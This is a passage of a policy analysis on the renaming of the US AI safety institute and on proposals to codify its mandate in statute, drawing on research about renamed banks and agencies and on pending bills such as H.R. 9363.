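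The researchers collected annual balance sheets for 24,629 banks from 1912 to 1925. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison banks whose earlier trends resemble those of the banks under study, then measures how far the groups diverge.

| What the bank did | Estimated effect through 1925 |
|---|---|
| Kept its German name | Deposits, assets and market share fell by more than 40% relative to other banks |
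| Took a neutral name, such as "Farmers Bank" | Avoided 75–85% of that loss |
| Took a patriotic name, such as "American Bank" | Avoided all of it |

These are large effects, and the conditions matched the argument for protection almost exactly. Customers had turned against a word in the banks' names, the banks had done nothing to provoke them, and changing the name did not alter how the banks took deposits and made loans. The main weakness is that so few banks kept their names. Those banks also chose to keep them, although their finances had looked similar to those of the other German-named banks before the war.

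Jaremski and colleagues contrast the banks they studied with companies that changed their names because of something they had done. The airline ValuJet, for example, became AirTran in 1997 after a fatal crash the year before. The US institute has something in common with both groups. Officials who disliked "safety" as a Biden-era slogan were like the banks' customers in 1917. But only a change in the institute's work could satisfy those who disliked its guidance for regulators.

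A bank also has thousands of customers, so it can recover gradually as some return. The institute depends on a few people in government, so one hostile official can hurt it more than losing many customers would hurt a bank.

### Why governments rename agencies

Political scientists have mostly studied why governments change names, not whether the renamed bodies gain support. *What's in a name?* (Yesilkagit, Bezes and Fleischer, 2022) uses more than 17,000 observations of units inside German, Dutch and French ministries between 1980 and 2013. Changes of government and governments' ideological positions both made renaming more likely, though the pattern differed between countries.

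In *Political time in public bureaucracies*, the same three researchers (Fleischer, Bezes and Yesilkagit, 2023) added Norway to the comparison and studied how long ministerial units last. They found that the most significant predictors were the ideological shift from one cabinet to the next and how extreme a cabinet's position was.

It is hard to show that renaming protects a unit, because a minister who renames one has usually decided to keep it. Renamed units could therefore outlast others even if their new names made no difference. A fair test would compare units that faced the same threat when only some of them changed their names, as happened with the wartime banks.

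Governments also use names to advertise their priorities. In 2010 the Dutch Ministry of Justice became the Ministry of Security and Justice, which Leiden University (2024) links to the government's focus on security and counterterrorism. *What is a Name For?*, by Bezes, Fleischer and colleagues, suggests that politicians may also rename a body to appear responsive while changing nothing else. It proposes telling the two apart by checking whether a reorganisation accompanied the new name. By that test, the US institute's second renaming had almost no substance, unlike its first.

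Some evidence links ministry names to policy. Jale Tosun compared 43 countries and found that those with both "energy" and "economy" in a ministry's name were quicker to adopt renewable energy targets. The link was weaker, and not statistically significant, for ministries that combined "economy" with "climate" or "environment". A government that cares about energy may well choose both the name and the target, so the name may not have caused the quicker adoption.

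Governments sometimes rename departments for reasons that have little to do with policy. Greenway argues in *What's in a Whitehall name change?* that a weak British prime minister can use a grander departmental title as an easy way to promote a powerful colleague. One minister, Alan Johnson, came within moments of running a "Department of Productivity, Energy, Industry And Science".

### Reputation with several audiences

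The political scientist Daniel Carpenter treats an agency's reputation as a source of power, because politicians find it harder to close or overrule an agency that outsiders consider competent and fair. *Machine Learning for Public Administration Research, with Application to Organizational Reputation* (2018) summarises an article in which Carpenter and George Krause identify three problems that depend on reputation: keeping broad support, handling enemies and disappointed supporters, and appearing both consistent and flexible.

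A new name may please some audiences but worry others. Dropping "safety" could calm an opponent in the White House but make a researcher or a foreign partner wonder whether the institute still prioritizes the same risks. Repeated changes also make it hard for an institute to appear consistent, and the US institute has now had three names in three years.

AI companies do not seem to have minded the new name. Three more signed testing agreements in May 2026, and by August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, ABC News reported. But OpenAI had wanted a stronger role for the institute before the renaming, and in March 2025 it proposed to "reimagine" the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. Three months later, Lutnick's task list made the centre industry's "primary point of contact", so the companies had a reason to support it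 regardless of its name.

### Three views of the US institute's renaming

**The new name saved the institute.** In February 2025 NIST was reportedly preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Yet Lutnick had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing. He needed a way to keep the testing without appearing to keep a Biden programme, and the new name provided one.

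No official has said publicly that the institute would have closed without a new name. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the closest to a named supporter of this view. He welcomed the institute's survival, but MacKenzie reported that he credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Carson did not claim that the name had won that support.

The timing also counts against this view, because Axios reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts earlier in 2025, while it still had its old name. The name that officials abandoned that May even kept the word "safety". The evidence is still consistent with a more careful version of the argument, in which the administration may have needed a visible break with Biden and almost any new name would have provided one.

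**With the new name, the government gave up the principle that safety is its responsibility.** In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argue that the change "codifies governing intent". They accept that security work is easier to measure, but say it may be narrow, because "safety" implies a wider commitment to reducing harm and preparing for long-term risks. On this view, the damage is gradual, as researchers who care about those risks apply elsewhere and those who stay must justify projects that once needed no defence.

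NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its research consortium in May 2026, which fits this prediction. NIST said the new name reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Having already removed "safety" from the institute's name probably made this change easier, although the AI Action Plan would have been a reason for it anyway.

Carvão and colleagues also examined 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. About 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with few restraints, while close to 94% of civil society submissions focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. The figures support their complaint that the administration sided with industry, but the comments were about the whole plan, and commenters are not a random sample of the public. Nobody has published figures on applications to the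 institute, so the effect on hiring is unknown.

**The new name mattered much less than money and leadership.** Before the announcement, Axios wrote that resources for NIST would be a key indicator of the administration's priorities, more so than a name. Carson said similarly of the British renaming, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Trade reporters disagreed about how much had changed in Washington. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a "major change", whereas FedScoop wrote that the institute's main role was "more or less the same".

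Later events favour this view. The White House could remove Collin Burns as director, and officials could halt public reports, without changing the centre's name. The flat appropriation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could mean either that the name was irrelevant or that the new name prevented a cut.

The three views differ most clearly about what would have happened if Lutnick had left the name alone.

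| View | The likely result with the old name | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The name saved the institute | Closure, or the loss of most of its staff | A plan to close it that officials dropped once they had a new name |
| The name gave up on safety | The same security tests, with more work on other harms | Fewer applications from safety researchers, or more rejected projects, after June 2025 |
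| The name mattered little | The same tasks, money and changes of director | Internal decisions on budgets and tasks that never turned on the name |

The third view is the most convincing on present evidence. The British institute also dropped "safety" from its name but had no similar upheaval, so losing the word does not by itself explain the American centre's troubles. The change could still affect recruitment, but that would take years to appear.

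### Renaming to claim ownership

A politician may also rename something to associate it with himself, rather than to protect it with a neutral name. President Trump had complained about the term "artificial intelligence" since launching the AI Action Plan in July 2025, when he said that he disliked anything "artificial". Hendrix reports that Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" in December 2025 and opened a poll on Truth Social on 19 September 2026, with options that included "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence". Three days later he announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations, telling the assembly, "Let's see if I have any power."

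Allies soon took up the term. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, Mark Zuckerberg used the term on Meta's earnings call, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, defended it in an interview. Hendrix connects the campaign to Trump's wish to appear dominant.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, went further on 2 November by renaming its AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy" and releasing a browser extension that replaces "AI" with "SI" on any web page. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond compared adjusting to the new term to getting used to "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico.

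Hammond adopted Trump's term partly for technical reasons, but he does not use its official meaning. He reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed systems that outperform human experts in several ways, and says that "artificial intelligence" also covers chess engines and spam filters. Trump's order does not make this distinction, and Hammond recommended that this and future administrations avoid mixing the two terms. His usage is close to what the Democratic representative Ted Lieu expects from Congress.

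A name that marks ownership can also create opponents, such as California's governor, who ordered state agencies to keep the old term. The term "superintelligence", now in the US institute's name, also has an older meaning that frightens people. Jason Blazakis, in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), points out that some researchers associate superintelligence with human extinction. Giella reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence.

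The new name may help the institute while Trump is president, since few of his officials will want to attack a body that uses his preferred term. It could become a burden if a president from the other party takes office in January 2029, since that president could have as much reason to dislike "Super Intelligence" as Trump's officials had to dislike "safety".

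## Writing an institute's mandate into statute

If Congress codified the US institute, a commerce secretary would need a new law, not just an announcement, to close it or drop one of its duties. Agencies founded by statute seem to last longer, as Lewis found, but how much protection a statute gives depends on its terms.

### What a statute can settle

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts, is a useful model because it existed before it had a statute. George Osborne, then chancellor, set it up by announcement in May 2010, and Parliament passed an Act for it the next year. The Act requires the office to publish forecasts at least twice a year, gives it "complete discretion" in how it does the work, and lets a committee of MPs veto the appointment of its leaders. If Osborne had only promised these things, his successor could have withdrawn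 the promise.

The simplest benefit of a statute for an AI safety institute would be fixed tasks. Secretary Lutnick used a press statement to drop the work on authenticating AI-generated content, which he could not have done if Congress had assigned it. A statute can also specify who appoints the director, whom the director answers to and how long the term lasts. Such terms do not make a director impossible to remove, but Collin Burns had none to invoke when the White House removed him.

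Hiring powers are a stronger reason to legislate. An institute competes with AI companies for researchers, and an announcement cannot exempt it from federal rules on recruitment and pay.

A duty to publish would matter most to outsiders. In June 2026, officials could tell the centre to pause its public reports because no law required it to issue any. A statute saying that the director "shall" publish, rather than "may", would give the director a legal reason to refuse such an instruction.

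### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give its committees expert analysis of new technologies. The founding Act gave the office a list of tasks, a director with a six-year term, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties. It also authorised "such sums as may be necessary" for every year after the first two. The office published about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

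After winning both houses in November 1994, Republicans wanted to cut Congress's own costs before cutting spending elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment had about 200 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Its critics complained that its reports arrived too late to affect votes and overlapped with other agencies' work, and some Republicans resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence plans. For fiscal 1996, Congress provided only enough money to close the office, which shut at the end of September 1995.

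Congress never repealed the Act, which is still in title 2 of the US Code. Supporters therefore need only an appropriation to reopen the office, and have tried several times to get one. In 2019 a House spending bill included $6 million for it, but the final law did not. Congress has instead paid for similar work at GAO, its audit agency.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was easier to close than the US institute might be, because it worked only for Congress and had no department or industry to defend it. But OTA's statute was stronger than anything now proposed for the institute, and it still did not guarantee funding for even one year.

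A statute also does little if the people in charge do not want to use it. In 2007 Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, an independent agency. The board then had no members for more than four years, because presidents were slow to nominate them and the Senate slow to confirm them. In Britain, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility. The 2011 Act allowed this until Parliament amended it in 2024.

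### The House bill

The bill closest to codifying the US institute is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with four cosponsors, one of them a Democrat, Valerie Foushee. A week later the House science committee approved it 29 to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup* record.

The House Science Committee worked from a replacement text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The amendment would put a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. That name would have kept the initials CAISI, which the institute was then using. The table compares the amendment's provisions with the institute's present tasks.

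| Subject | Present task list | H.R. 9363 substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | AI risks, "including" those to national and economic security; names radiological and nuclear threats as well |
| Classified testing | Not listed; the centre leads unclassified tests | Classified or unclassified, as appropriate |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary, and closed to those located in adversary countries |
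| Standards | Security guidelines and voluntary standards | Support for NIST's laboratories on security and reliability, including interpretability and data centres |
| Adversaries' AI | Assess it and track international competition | Same |
| Foreign regulation | Guard against "burdensome" rules | None |
| Institutes abroad | Represent US interests | May exchange information and staff, except with adversaries |
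| White House | None | A place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes |

The bill keeps the testing, drops the task of opposing other countries' regulations, and covers more than "demonstrable" risks. The institute's director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which might have helped during the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

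The bill does not restore the work on discrimination and privacy that Lutnick left out. Foushee proposed an amendment to add assessments of AI's risks to children, but withdrew it. The same day, the committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 8893, that would direct NIST to support research and standards for detecting and authenticating AI-generated content. This was one of the institute's original subjects, but H.R. 8893 would not necessarily assign the work to the institute.

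The bill does less to secure publication than its supporters might expect. The director "may" publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", so officials could repeat the pause of June 2026 without breaking this law. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), dated 16 June, required the centre to publish the standards and guidelines it helped to develop. The substitute lacks that duty, although the committee's record describes the changes as "conforming and technical". The substitute also adds a weaker protection, that publications should go through NIST's own review procedures where the director finds this practicable.

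The bill requires the commerce secretary to report every year to one committee in each house, so Congress would learn what the centre was doing even if the public did not. The report must cover the centre's budget, its staffing gaps, and any AI capabilities that could soon affect national security.

The director's position would be weak. The secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, with no fixed term and no Senate vote. The text also does not forbid informal reporting to the White House.

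### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, double what Congress allowed the centre in 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed and that the amount should be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor.

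The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want the authorisation to "undermine future progress on the bill". He evidently thought a larger number could lose the bill votes later. Since the $20 million is only an authorisation, accepting it to get a statute may be a sensible trade.

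The cap on experts is harder to defend. The secretary could hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries no higher than the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that too, because the right number was unclear. The secretary could still hire other staff under the normal rules, but 15 is a small number for a centre that would test American and foreign models, help write standards and brief the White House.

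The committee accepted three additions by voice vote. They cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessment of trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves.

The substitute would also add an entry to the parent law's table of contents titled "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", the name the bill was meant to replace. It refers to the head of NIST as an under secretary for "Standards and Innovation", although the legal title ends in "Technology". More seriously, it directs the secretary to "establish" a centre without mentioning the existing one, its staff or its agreements with developers. A savings clause would remove any doubt about those agreements.

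The bill would also write the abbreviation "AI" into the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. It came three months before President Trump told agencies to stop using the abbreviation. If Congress passed the text unchanged, the institute's legal name would contain a term that its staff are supposed to avoid in letters and on websites.

### Rival bills

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the main Senate proposal, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), in February 2026. The bill would write the institute into NIST's founding statute as the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. The centre's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, and the bill lists 17 functions for it.

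Some of those functions go beyond H.R. 9363. The centre would develop ways to detect and label AI-generated content, including watermarks, and would have to publish security tools and guidelines for people who maintain AI training systems. It would also list occupations in which AI training is a priority, a task that has little to do with testing models. The House bill defines the centre more clearly as an evaluator, while the Senate bill makes it a general source of technical advice.

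The Senate bill's history has some bearing on whether renaming wins support. Its 2024 version would have codified the AI Safety Institute. The Senate commerce committee approved it, but it was left out of that year's defence bill after a few Republicans, including Ted Cruz, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Cruz now chairs the committee that has the new version. The sponsors have adapted to the administration's language, and the Office of Senator Todd Young describes the 2026 text as reflecting the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding of CAISI". This shows they expected the new name to help, but the bill has not passed.

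In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also included a provision to codify the institute in a much larger draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under that draft, federal law would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). H.R. 9363 separates the institute from the dispute over state laws, which may explain the unanimous vote.

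The two representatives then turned the draft's rules for developers of frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced with four colleagues in July. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August one of those colleagues, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September with new language on containing AI systems. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House energy and commerce committee.

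*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead create a cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Companies would have to pause advanced development until the agency was running. The agency would have the compulsory powers that H.R. 9363 expressly denies the institute, but it would face far more opposition.

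### The defence bill in December 2026

H.R. 9363 appears to have gone no further than the June committee vote. Its best chance of becoming law this year was probably the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes and to which members attach unrelated measures. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through that bill. According to LawAI, a research group, the version Trump signed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a new body, a steering committee on advanced AI.

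This year's defense bill ran into trouble on 8 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, but the two chambers introduced different versions within hours of each other. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's report that it was unclear how the chambers would reconcile the two versions.

The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), contains a water resources bill and a forestry bill, so its managers were willing to include other legislation. None of its nine divisions has AI in its title, so any provision on the institute would most likely be in the last, "Other Matters".

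The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Britain's missing AI bill

The British government once intended to give its institute a legal basis. In July 2024 the new Labour government set out its plans for legislation in the King's Speech and promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle said that a bill would make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. He renamed the institute three months later, but the bill did not appear.

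In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. He has a practical argument, because most leading developers are American and Britain acting alone might struggle to enforce demands on them.

That argument, however, is about regulating companies, and is not a reason to leave the institute itself without a statute. Parliament could pass a short Act, with no new duties for companies, that set out the institute's tasks, protected its right to publish and gave MPs a say over its director, as it did for the Office for Budget Responsibility.

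Ministers might still hesitate because an arm's-length institute could lose the close contact with the prime minister that now gets its warnings heard. Companies might also become more guarded if a law gave the institute powers over them, and a legal right to access a model would not necessarily secure the help they now give voluntarily. The concern about companies is an argument against compulsory access, but hardly against a duty to publish.

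Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a separate AI Authority in private member's bills since 2023. The Authority would coordinate regulators, but creating it would not settle the institute's own position.

### Would a statute freeze the mandate?

AI changes faster than Congress usually legislates, so a list of tasks written into statute today could soon have staff working on the wrong problems. For example, the committee had to add AI agents and automated AI research to H.R. 9363 when the bill was only a week old. The present list is easier to keep current because a commerce secretary can update it in an afternoon.

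One way drafters can avoid this is to leave technical definitions to officials. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, but lets the European Commission change the threshold. H.R. 9363 has no such threshold. It gives NIST 180 days to define the "covered" AI systems that the centre will evaluate, and lets it update the definition afterwards.

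The bill also lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system" and take other actions needed for the centre's general purposes. The commerce secretary may study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it a separate agency, and may recommend new powers to Congress.

These provisions answer most of the objection, but they restore much of the discretion that codification was supposed to limit. NIST must agree its definition with several other offices, including the president's science adviser, and a narrow definition could shrink the centre's work without a vote in Congress. A flexible mandate helps keep the institute from becoming obsolete, but it offers less protection against a hostile administration. The lack of a firm duty to publish in the bill is harder to justify, because such a duty would be less likely to go out of date than a list of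 risks.

Some of the provisions that would be hard to reverse do not favour the institute. Information that a company gives the centre would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the centre could not publish it without the company's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity concerned. These protections should encourage companies to cooperate. But if the information revealed a serious danger, the officials best placed to act might be barred from using it, and only Congress could lift the restriction.

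An expiry date is the last safeguard against a frozen mandate, because it forces Congress to reconsider the law. H.R. 9363 would expire five years after enactment. If Trump signed it in December 2026, the institute's legal basis would lapse in December 2031, about three months into the final fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.
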